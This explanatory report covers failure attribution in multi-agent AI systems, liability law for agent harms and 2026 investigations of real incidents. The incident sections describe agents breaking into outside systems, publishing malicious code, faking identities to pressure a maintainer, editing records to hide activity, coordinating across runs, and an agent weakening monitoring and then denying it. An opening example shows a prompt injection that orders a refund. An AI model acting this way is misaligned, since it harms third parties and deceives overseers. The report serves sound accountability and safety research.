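Even within one agent, the step that carries out a harmful action may not be the step that caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer support agent that receives a message with hidden text telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, makes the refund call and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call moved the money, but the agent went wrong one step earlier, when it decided to follow the hidden text.

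### Would correcting one step have prevented the failure?

The usual test for causation is counterfactual: keep everything before a step as it was, correct that step, and see whether the failure still occurs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is a "decisive error" if

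$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one gets the blame.

Suppose the failure in the flight example is the purchase of a fare above €300 without the user's approval. If the agency's agent had included the €300 rule in its order, `del-2`, the airline's agent would have had to return to the agency with the €2,140 offer, and the agency could have asked the user. Leaving out the rule was therefore a decisive error.

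The test works only if the auditor already knows what counts as a mistake. The purchase also wouldn't have happened if the airline's agent had refused the order or the user had decided not to travel, but neither was required to do so. The result also depends on how the failure is defined. If the complaint is that the user didn't get an economy ticket for under €300, a correct order might have changed nothing, because the cheap fare had already expired.

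### Two errors that were each enough

Now suppose the user's agent passed on the limit as €3,000 by mistake, and the agency's agent ignored price limits once the cheap fare expired.

| Limit passed on by the user's agent | Agency's agent | €2,140 ticket bought without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 (error) | Ignores the limit (error) | Yes |
| €300 | Ignores the limit (error) | Yes |
| €3,000 (error) | Respects the limit | Yes |
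| €300 | Respects the limit | No |

Correcting either error alone would not have prevented the purchase, so under a strict counterfactual test neither agent caused it. Zhang and colleagues' definition can give a different answer, because it allows the later actions to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If the auditor corrects the limit and assumes that the agency's agent then respects it, the failure disappears and the user's agent gets all the blame, even though the agency's agent would have ignored the correct limit too.

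*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step at a time and reruns everything after it, so it would normally miss both errors too. It draws on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of causation, which in its full form handles the case better because it lets the auditor test one error with the other absent. If the agency's error is corrected, the wrong limit determines the outcome, and vice versa, so both errors count as causes.

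Shah divides responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the errors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the probability of failure. In the table, whichever error comes first is enough to cause the purchase and the other adds nothing, so each gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In Shah's own example, the failure needs both errors, whereas in the flight variant either one is enough. A one-step test then makes each error in Shah's example look fully responsible, while the Shapley value again gives each of them half. The equal split is reasonable, but it doesn't tell the companies whether fixing either agent would prevent a repeat, as in Shah's example, or whether they have to fix both, as in the flight variant, and they need to know this.

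### Rerunning the agents

An auditor can reason about what would have happened if a step had gone differently, or rerun the task to find out. Shah's software keeps the steps before a chosen point, has the model decide the next step again, and runs the task to the end. It does this many times because the model may choose differently each time. Rerunning from an early, harmless step also reruns every later step, which can make the early step appear to have caused the failure. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still changes the failure rate.

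The software found the causes that Shah had planted in small synthetic models, but this is only weak evidence of how well it works on real agents. It also excludes tools with real side effects, so an auditor would need a simulated airline with the fares of 28 May to rerun the flight booking.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish a failure's cause from something that happened alongside it. They want researchers to rerun the agent from a saved state and measure how faithfully that state reproduces the original run. They tested this by restoring snapshots of 24 states in an environment where tools failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed,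 and for 20 when 20% failed. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The test used a fixed script instead of a model, and the final outcomes never differed, so it doesn't show how often an unfaithful rerun would lead an auditor to blame the wrong agent.

### The Who&When benchmark

Most research on automated failure attribution asks a language model to read the log, without rerunning the system. The starting point is Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. The systems had to answer questions that often required web research. Of the logs, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled, and these have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team of five agents, and some have more than a hundred steps.

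Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those cases until they agreed.

In the researchers' tests, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It named the right step in 14.2% of cases when it judged one step at a time. No single method achieved both results. Random guesses would have found the right step about 11.6% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of log.

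The answer also depends on the rule for assigning blame. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the point at which the failure became inevitable. Suppose the agency had a second agent that compared orders with customers' rules, and it let `del-2` through. Chen and colleagues would then blame the checker, while Zhang and colleagues would blame the agent that wrote the order. Both choices are defensible, so a report on a failure should state which rule it used. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as a sign that the failure itself is ambiguous.

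### How accurate are the methods of 2026?

The best methods now find the right step in almost half of the Who&When cases. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows hand-overs and repeated details back through the log, much as an auditor can follow parent identifiers back from the ticket. Given the correct answers to the original questions, the method found the right step in 46.7% of cases with GLM-5.3-Flash and the right agent in 69.6% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

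In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) judge whether an agent that received information introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. Their method traced the failure to the right step in 86 of the 184 cases (46.7%) without using the correct answers.

Current models trace failures fairly well with a plain prompt. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of hand-crafted logs, and Opus 4.8 found the right step in 39.3%. These percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 logs, where each log would count for 3.6 percentage points. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal values of a small open model. The classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt on the same model, so the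 internal values held more information about the error than the model's answers showed.

Accuracy falls sharply in long runs. On LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, Luo and colleagues found the exact step in only 22% to 24% of cases and came within five steps in 33% to 36%.

Accuracy also depends on where the errors come from. Some benchmarks inject a mistake into a run, so researchers know the correct answer without hours of labelling. Guo and colleagues tested both injected and naturally occurring errors.

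| Failed runs | Origin of the error | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated teams | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Injected | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Injected | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Injected | 65.4% | 65.4% |

For Magentic-One, the method found 80.9% of the injected errors but only 31.0% of the natural ones. The length of the natural logs probably explains part of the gap. Injection can also leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found them in two other systems from Who&When Pro. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately, and so couldn't check one step against another, found the injected error in all 311 runs of one system and in 95% of 3,276 runs of the other. The results on natural errors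 are therefore a better guide to real disputes.

Attribution also depends on what the log contains. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably attribute the failure from the logs, which record only what the agents produced. On their own set of 220 failures, adding the agents' inputs and configuration raised accuracy from 54% to 66% in identifying the agent and from 17% to 30% in identifying the step. Also letting the method rerun the system raised step accuracy by only three more points. For a company with a limited budget, keeping the inputs seems more worthwhile than rerunning the system.

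These tools can help a developer decide where to look first, but they are too unreliable to settle a dispute. Even the 69.6% result on Who&When means blaming the wrong agent in about three cases out of ten. The flight example is easier than most of these cases because the €300 rule is either in a message or missing from it. If both sides have signed records of what they sent and received, an auditor can find where the rule disappeared without using a model.

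### Recovering authorship without logs

Sometimes only the final text survives, for example because someone copied it into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose implicit execution tracing, which hides the author's identity in the text as an agent writes it:

1. Each agent has its own key, which makes the model slightly more likely to choose certain tokens. The favoured tokens change with the preceding text.
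2. An auditor with a register of all the keys moves a 64-token window along the final text and scores how well each stretch fits each key.
3. Where the best-fitting key changes, the auditor marks a boundary and assigns the text on each side to an agent.

In the main tests, with groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that guessed from the text alone were right for less than 33% of tokens. The marks had no significant effect on the agents' scores in arithmetic and school mathematics.

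In a second, much harder test, the researchers removed all agent names from Who&When logs, used the marks to restore them, and then asked a model which agent had caused the failure. The model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the marks. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because a judge can hardly name the right agent when every agent has the same name. Picking at random from a list of the agents would have been more accurate, since Zhang and colleagues put the accuracy of random guesses at 29.1% on the algorithm-generated logs, which the test mainly used. The method is good at identifying who wrote a text, but so far it has helped little in finding whose error caused a failure.

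Text marks also can't recover most of what an agent does. *TRACE* (2026) notes that they are largely lost once an agent's decisions become tool calls and action records, so it places its marks in the agent's behaviour instead. In the flight example, text marks would be of little use if the agency's agent had placed its order as a structured request. Text marks also reveal the order of passages in the final text, but not which agents communicated. If an agent consulted three others and used none of their words, the text wouldn't show it.

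Heavy rewriting gradually erases the marks. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by more than five points. The method also assumes that every agent cooperates and that nobody tries to remove or forge a mark. Because the same keys create and check the marks, anyone who holds the register could probably write text that appears to come from any agent on it.

### Failures without a faulty agent

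Suppose the user had asked only to hear about any fare above €300 before the purchase. The agency's agent sends a notice about the €2,140 fare and, following company procedure, buys the ticket if nobody objects within two minutes. The user's agent has instructions to forward questions immediately and save notices for an evening summary, so it saves this one. Both agents follow their instructions, but the agency buys the ticket before the user hears about the fare.

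Either agent could have prevented the purchase by acting differently, but neither made a mistake that an auditor could correct, so there is no decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition. A model required to name one agent will still do so. Who&When assigns every failure to a single agent and step, so it can't be used to measure how often a method wrongly blames one agent for a problem between agents.

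Such problems appear to be common. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), MAST, a study of more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems, found that breakdowns in coordination and flaws in system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. When an outcome arises from joint behaviour, Nian and colleagues recommend in *Auditable Agents* that auditors reconstruct the relevant network of interactions instead of a single chain. In this case, the network would include the notice, the decision to save it, the two-minute wait and the purchase. The auditor would also need both companies' procedures, because the conflict is between those procedures.

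Who can fix the conflict depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that failures can emerge from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. They distinguish three settings:

- One organisation governs all the agents. It could change either procedure itself and test the two agents together.
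- Several organisations share an environment with agreed rules. A booking platform could require that silence never counts as approval.
- Agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The companies would have to rely on public standards and collective action.

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to work out which setting applies, choose controls that suit it, and recognise where their own control ends. They also want policymakers to look at risks that no existing organisation can control. In the flight example, a shared rule about silence would be easy to write, but the agency has little reason to propose one while customers pay for tickets they didn't want.

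## Who answers for the harm an agent causes?

If the booking agency's agent buys a ticket because the user didn't object within two minutes, both agents may have followed their instructions, but someone still has to bear the €2,140 cost. Courts often deal with losses like this. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake, and a manufacturer for a defective product even if nobody in the factory was careless. Conversely, the airline may owe nothing even though its agent issued the ticket, because it filled a valid order.

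An agent can't compensate anyone for the harm it causes. It isn't a legal person, so it can't own money or make a contract for itself, and nobody can sue it. Reid and colleagues add that the threat of liability or dismissal doesn't deter an agent, and that agents' identities are transient. An operator can delete an agent after a bad purchase and start an identical one a minute later.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but by 2020 it saw no need to give AI systems legal personality. The idea has a precedent in companies, which aren't human but can be made to pay damages. But if an agent were a legal person, its operator could give it only €100, let it take large risks, and tell anyone it harmed to claim against the agent.

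*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, starts from the principle that an automated system's authority always comes from a person or organisation. An auditor can therefore follow the delegation chain back to someone who could answer for the action. But a user who lets an agent book flights hasn't agreed to bear the cost of every mistake it makes.

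### Finding fault afterwards or assigning responsibility in advance

One approach is to reconstruct the failure and charge whoever made the decisive error. This puts the cost on the company that can correct the mistake, not on companies that were careful. However, tracing causes is unreliable when the evidence is poor, and this approach doesn't settle who should pay in the two-minute case.

The alternative is to settle in advance who answers for what. A booking platform could require the company placing an order to compensate the customer if the order breaks the customer's limits. The customer would then have to prove only that the €300 rule existed and that nobody had asked for approval. The company would owe compensation even if nobody could tell which agent lost the rule or how.

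The agency would pay even if the user's agent had passed on the wrong limit, which would be unfair to the agency and give the operator of the user's agent little reason to correct the fault. A right of recourse, which lets the company that paid recover the money from the company at fault, removes much of this problem. The companies would still need good records to settle that claim, but the user wouldn't have to wait for the result.

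### Three ways to divide the duties

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus assigns duties to each type of company under ten principles, such as auditability and traceable identity. The table applies some of them to the flight.

| Party | Duty | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provide verifiable information about the model and signal material changes | Warn that an update may change how agents respond to expired fares |
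| Agent developer | Build logging for inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and let users inspect it | Give the log a place for price rules and approvals |
| Operator | Configure and protect the logs, and use them to respond to incidents | Switch the logging on and notice that an order has lost its price rule |
| Cloud platform | Bind credentials to a trusted environment | Stop a thief from using the agency's credential on another machine |
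| Whoever runs the orchestration layer | Keep the audit trail coherent across agents and companies | Unclear |

The orchestration layer, the software that divides a task among several agents, is usually easy to identify inside one company. In the flight example, however, no common software directs all three agents. The operator of the user's agent started the task and the agency made the purchase, so each could reasonably say that the other should keep the trail together. This duty matters most in this kind of case, but it has no clear owner unless the companies agree on one beforehand.

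IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, places more responsibility on the operator. It says that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Under the framework, an operator that buys its agent from a supplier should set out each side's obligations on security, performance and data protection in the contract, and ask for an identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the supplier can't provide these, the operator should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

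The framework also divides responsibility inside the company. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams look for weaknesses, and staff report problems. In one of the framework's case studies, PwC Singapore assigns each use of an agent for drafting reports to an owner, who remains accountable for how people use it.

IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments, and suggests that users could set their own thresholds, as the user did with the €300 rule. If the person who should approve is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. An agency that followed this advice wouldn't treat two minutes of silence as consent. The framework doesn't determine who compensates the customer if an operator ignores its recommendations. A small agency may also have little power to negotiate logging terms with a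 large developer.

Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, including its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails that constrain it. If a supplier runs the agent or its model, they treat the supplier and the customer as jointly deploying one agent. The flight would then have three answerable parties, one for each agent. This is better than having none, but it does not settle who answers for a failure that arises between agents.

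### What courts have decided

In the best-known decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a customer that they could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia replied that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

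Evidence helped decide the case. The customer had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal noted that Air Canada hadn't supplied the part of its conditions it wanted to rely on. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the same reasoning would make it hard for the booking agency to deny responsibility for an agent it had chosen to put in charge of purchases.

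In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades between computer programs. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The court held that the reversal breached Quoine's contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew, because the program always did what its code prescribed.

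This suggests that the airline could hold the agency to its order for the flight, even though no person at either company saw the price. The court's test works less well for an agent built on a language model. The developer may never have considered what the agent would do when a cheap fare expired, so what the developer knew does little to explain why the agent bought business class.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their AI didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that others share the blame. If the user sued in California, the agency couldn't argue that the agent decided by itself, but it could argue that the user's agent never passed on the €300 rule. The user would still need a legal basis for the claim,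 such as negligence or breach of contract, and evidence to support it.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software counts as a product, and its manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even without fault. The directive covers products first supplied in the EU from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, or the loss of private data. An unwanted ticket appears to fall outside all three, so the user would need national contract law or other rules to recover the €2,140.

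Suppose instead that the user's agent made room for the ticket file by deleting the user's family photos. That is a loss of private data, and the user could claim compensation from several companies:

- the company that developed the agent or sells it under its own name;
- the developer of the model inside it, if the model was defective and made the agent defective;
- a company that substantially modified the agent outside the manufacturer's control before supplying it or putting it into use.

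The directive also treats a company that develops an agent for its own use as a manufacturer. It applies mainly to developers, because an operator that runs someone else's agent unchanged generally doesn't count as a manufacturer.

If several companies are liable, the user can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then try to recover part of the money from the others. The companies can't exclude this liability by contract. If a defect in the agent contributed to the damage, the developer can't reduce its liability by blaming an attacker who hid instructions on a web page. But compensation may fall if the user was also at fault, for example by approving the deletion without reading the request.

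A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It can't do so if the defect comes from software or updates that remain under its control, as they often do with agents. A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable company, usually within an overall limit of ten years. A developer that deletes its logs after six months may therefore face a claim long after they are gone.

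EU countries have to write the directive into national law, and many were late. The law firm Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had drafts. A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties, so in a country that misses the deadline, the user may have to rely on older rules. In 2025, the European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims outside product liability.

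### American bills

Congress has several competing proposals, and none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In a dispute over the flight, the airline might count as a third party, but it is less clear whether the user would, because the agent was acting for the user.

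The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty among the grounds on which people, states and the federal government could sue. Under the bill, a developer that runs the system itself also counts as a deployer. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft of another bill, the Trump America AI Act, which would require developers and operators to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

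The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would give certain developers immunity from civil claims. VentureBeat (2025) reported that, in exchange, developers would have to disclose information about their models' training and specifications. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), filed in February, would protect developers that publish safety protocols and haven't caused harm intentionally or recklessly.

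### What a missing record does to each side's case

A claimant normally has to prove their case, so a record that can't settle the question favours the defendant. Bucci and Lu point out that without a record of the authority behind an action, people may see that it happened but not be able to tell whether anyone permitted it. In the flight example, the user would know that the agency bought the ticket but couldn't prove that it had received the €300 rule.

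The EU directive changes this for the claims it covers. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. The outcomes for the deleted photos might be as follows.

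| The developer's record | If the user must prove everything | Under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that the agent deleted the photos without being asked | The user has a strong case | The user has a strong case |
| Shows that the user ordered the deletion | The developer has a strong defence | The developer has a strong defence |
| Exists, but the developer withholds it | The user may lose, unless the court can force disclosure | The court presumes a defect |
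| Doesn't show who ordered the deletion | The user probably loses | The user may get a presumption by showing that a defect is likely |
| Never existed | The user probably loses | The same, unless the law required a log |

The last row is a weakness because the duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a developer that never recorded anything has nothing to disclose. The directive's recitals partly address this. Under them, a court should presume a product is defective if the law requires it to be able to log its operation and it can't. But the AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, and a booking agent is not one.

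The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission to clarify the presumptions and fears that countries will apply them differently. Their vagueness is a fair concern, since "excessive difficulties" could describe almost any case about a language model. But without the presumption, the injured person, who is least able to inspect the model, would have to explain its failure.

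A simple model shows how the burden of proof affects the decision to keep a log. Suppose the agency is at fault in a share $p$ of disputes, each dispute is about a loss $L$, and a log always reveals the truth. With a log, the agency pays $pL$ per dispute on average. Without one, it pays nothing if the user has to prove fault, but $L$ if the court presumes fault. With a presumption, a log therefore saves the agency

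$$L - pL = (1-p)L$$

If $p = 0.3$ and $L = €2{,}140$, the log saves the agency an average of €1,498 per dispute. If one booking in 10,000 leads to a dispute, logging is worth up to about 15 cents per booking. If the user has to prove fault, the same log costs the agency an average of €642 per dispute, on top of what it costs to run. In practice the difference is smaller, because the airline or the user's agent may have records that prove the agency's fault without the log, and logs help a company correct faults before they lead to more claims.

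The model also assumes that the agency can't choose which logs survive. If it could read each log before deciding whether to keep it, it would keep those showing it wasn't at fault and discard the rest. A receipt or a copy held by another company makes this much harder.

American procedure has a similar gap. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, but it doesn't apply to a company that never created the records. The most severe penalties, such as telling a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, require an intent to deprive the other side of the evidence. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't require them to keep logs either.

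The RISE Act and the Illinois bill would reward developers for documents about models and safety procedures. Those documents could help show whether a developer had been careful, but not what an agent bought on 28 May. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took all reasonable care, so an operator has less reason to keep a log for its defence. It might still want one to help recover the money from another company.

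### Should the operator, the developer or both pay?

The best argument for making operators pay is that they decide what an agent may do in a particular setting. The booking agency let its agent buy tickets, could have required approval for non-refundable fares, and earned money from the sale. It also holds the session log, and the user knows how to contact it but may not know which company developed the model.

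But an operator may be unable to see or correct a fault in a model that it rents. If an update makes the agent break price rules, a hundred small agencies could face claims for the same defect, and some might go bankrupt before they recovered anything from the developer. The operator may also be the victim. Someone who runs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on their own laptop is both its user and its operator, so if that agent exceeded the €300 limit, a rule that operators pay would leave them with the loss. The EU directive excludes non-commercial open-source software, so it wouldn't help them with such software either.

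Developers can correct a fault once for everyone. Reid and colleagues note that many agents may run from a single specification, so one flaw can appear in all of them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, argues for strict liability because it would push developers of the most advanced models to make them safe before release. Its model bill would also void contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability. Without such a ban, a developer could require every booking agency to pay its damages, which would leave the law with little effect.

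The objection is that a developer can't foresee everything operators will do with a general-purpose model. Suppose the agency's own software removed the €300 rule before the model saw it. The model would then have had no reason to ask for approval, and making its developer pay would give the agency little incentive to fix its software. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats developers as manufacturers except where a third party has substantially altered the model. That exception wouldn't apply here, because the agency changed the request, not the model.

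If the agency and the developer are jointly liable, the user can recover the whole €2,140 from either. The two companies, which have the logs and the contracts, can then argue about their shares. This suits cases where the record doesn't show which company is responsible, because the user no longer bears the loss. It also protects the user if one company is insolvent.

The main drawback of joint liability is that claimants will usually pursue the richest company, even if it contributed little to the harm. A developer might respond by raising prices for everyone or refusing to supply small agencies. If the developer's share is hard to prove, recovering it may cost more than the ticket. For a single wrong booking, it seems more sensible for the company that accepted the user's limits and placed the order to refund the money first, with a right to claim against the developer if the model was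 defective. Joint liability makes more sense for injuries and other large losses, where the operator may be unable to pay and the cost of a long dispute between companies is easier to justify.

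## What have real incidents shown about the evidence agents leave?

In 2026, investigators had to reconstruct several real incidents. Most began in cybersecurity tests called capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic ran some of these tests, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran others. Both had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking, and both kept transcripts of what the agents did.

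| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | Anthropic finds it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model enter the systems of three organisations | April or later | Anthropic finds all three on 24 July in a review of old transcripts |
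| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | June | The Australian government learns of it in September |
| Mythos 5 tries to put malicious code into a public software project | 25–28 July | AISI's security team notices unusual network traffic on 28 July |

### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

Anthropic began looking for incidents in its cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff started reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. They had found three incidents by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The prompts stated that the models had no internet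 access, but a misconfiguration had left them with access.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. A service's records of an agent's actions help only if someone there reads them, and even then they may not show who ran the agent. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, from an account registered with a disposable email address. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, but PyPI's records were very unlikely to lead anyone to Anthropic, whose transcript contained the link between the package and the agent.

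The July review missed a case because the agent searching for relevant transcripts left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and one of them contained the January break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but a Claude model was reviewing the work of other Claude models and may have shared their blind spots.

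### Two diagnoses from the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and Anthropic took this to be their belief. By September, it instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own words.

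Mythos 5's transcript lists more than 1,800 actions, including the publication of the package, its installation on 15 outside systems and the use of leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. Nobody disputed these actions, but people disagreed about what the model had understood. The answer affects the remedy, because fixing the test network might be enough if the model was honestly mistaken.

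To test the first diagnosis, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1% of them. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the session kept it from doing so.

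Investigators also paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model. Its answers depended on how they asked. Normally, it acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers, but this rose to 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it acknowledged possible harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. OpenAI reported in October that one of its agents had weakened safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's own account.

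### A malicious code change on GitHub

AISI noticed its incident much sooner, through general network monitoring rather than monitoring of the agent. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July the security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff looked at the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

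AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the agents to avoid using it against outsiders. Its staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. One of the ten runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports.

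The investigators had two sources of evidence, AISI's transcripts and the traces on GitHub. Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The edited page might have misled anyone who looked only at GitHub, but the transcripts also showed the editing. In the flight example, the airline's record corrects the agency's account of the order, while here the operator's record corrected the one on the outside service, so neither kind of record is always more reliable.

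AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. Removing such material protects other users but also takes evidence out of public view, so investigators need to copy it first.

One agent also left public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. This would be hard to see in an audit trail organised by task, because each run had its own transcript and nobody had formally delegated anything. An auditor would have to search across runs for shared accounts or files.

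In August, AISI still could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting on real people. It replayed the scenario to investigate and published the results on 23 October (AISI, 2026).

### What a replay can show

A replay reruns a session from a saved point, as in Shah's method for tracing causes, but AISI's investigators also changed what the model had read. In long sessions, the software around a model periodically replaces the earlier steps with a summary, because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) created such a summary of the session up to just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They edited the summary, then either resumed the task for up to 50 turns or asked the model questions. A simulator without internet access generated fake replies from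 outside services.

Each replay is only one of many possible continuations, so investigators have to run many. If the agent attacks in $k$ of $n$ replays under condition $c$, the estimated probability of an attack is

$$\hat{p}_c = \frac{k}{n}$$

Comparing $\hat{p}_c$ with and without an edit gives the effect of that edit. Suppose an auditor restarts the booking agency's agent 50 times just after the economy fare has expired, and it buys business class without asking in 30 of them. When the auditor repeats the €300 rule immediately before the decision, the agent does so in only two. The auditor can conclude that the agent was prone to this error and that a reminder would usually have prevented it. But only the original record can show that the agent made the error on 28 May, and no number of replays can establish exactly why.

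A single run can be misleading evidence of how an agent behaves. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, and in July Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic replayed the session, the model kept attacking in most of the continuations, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

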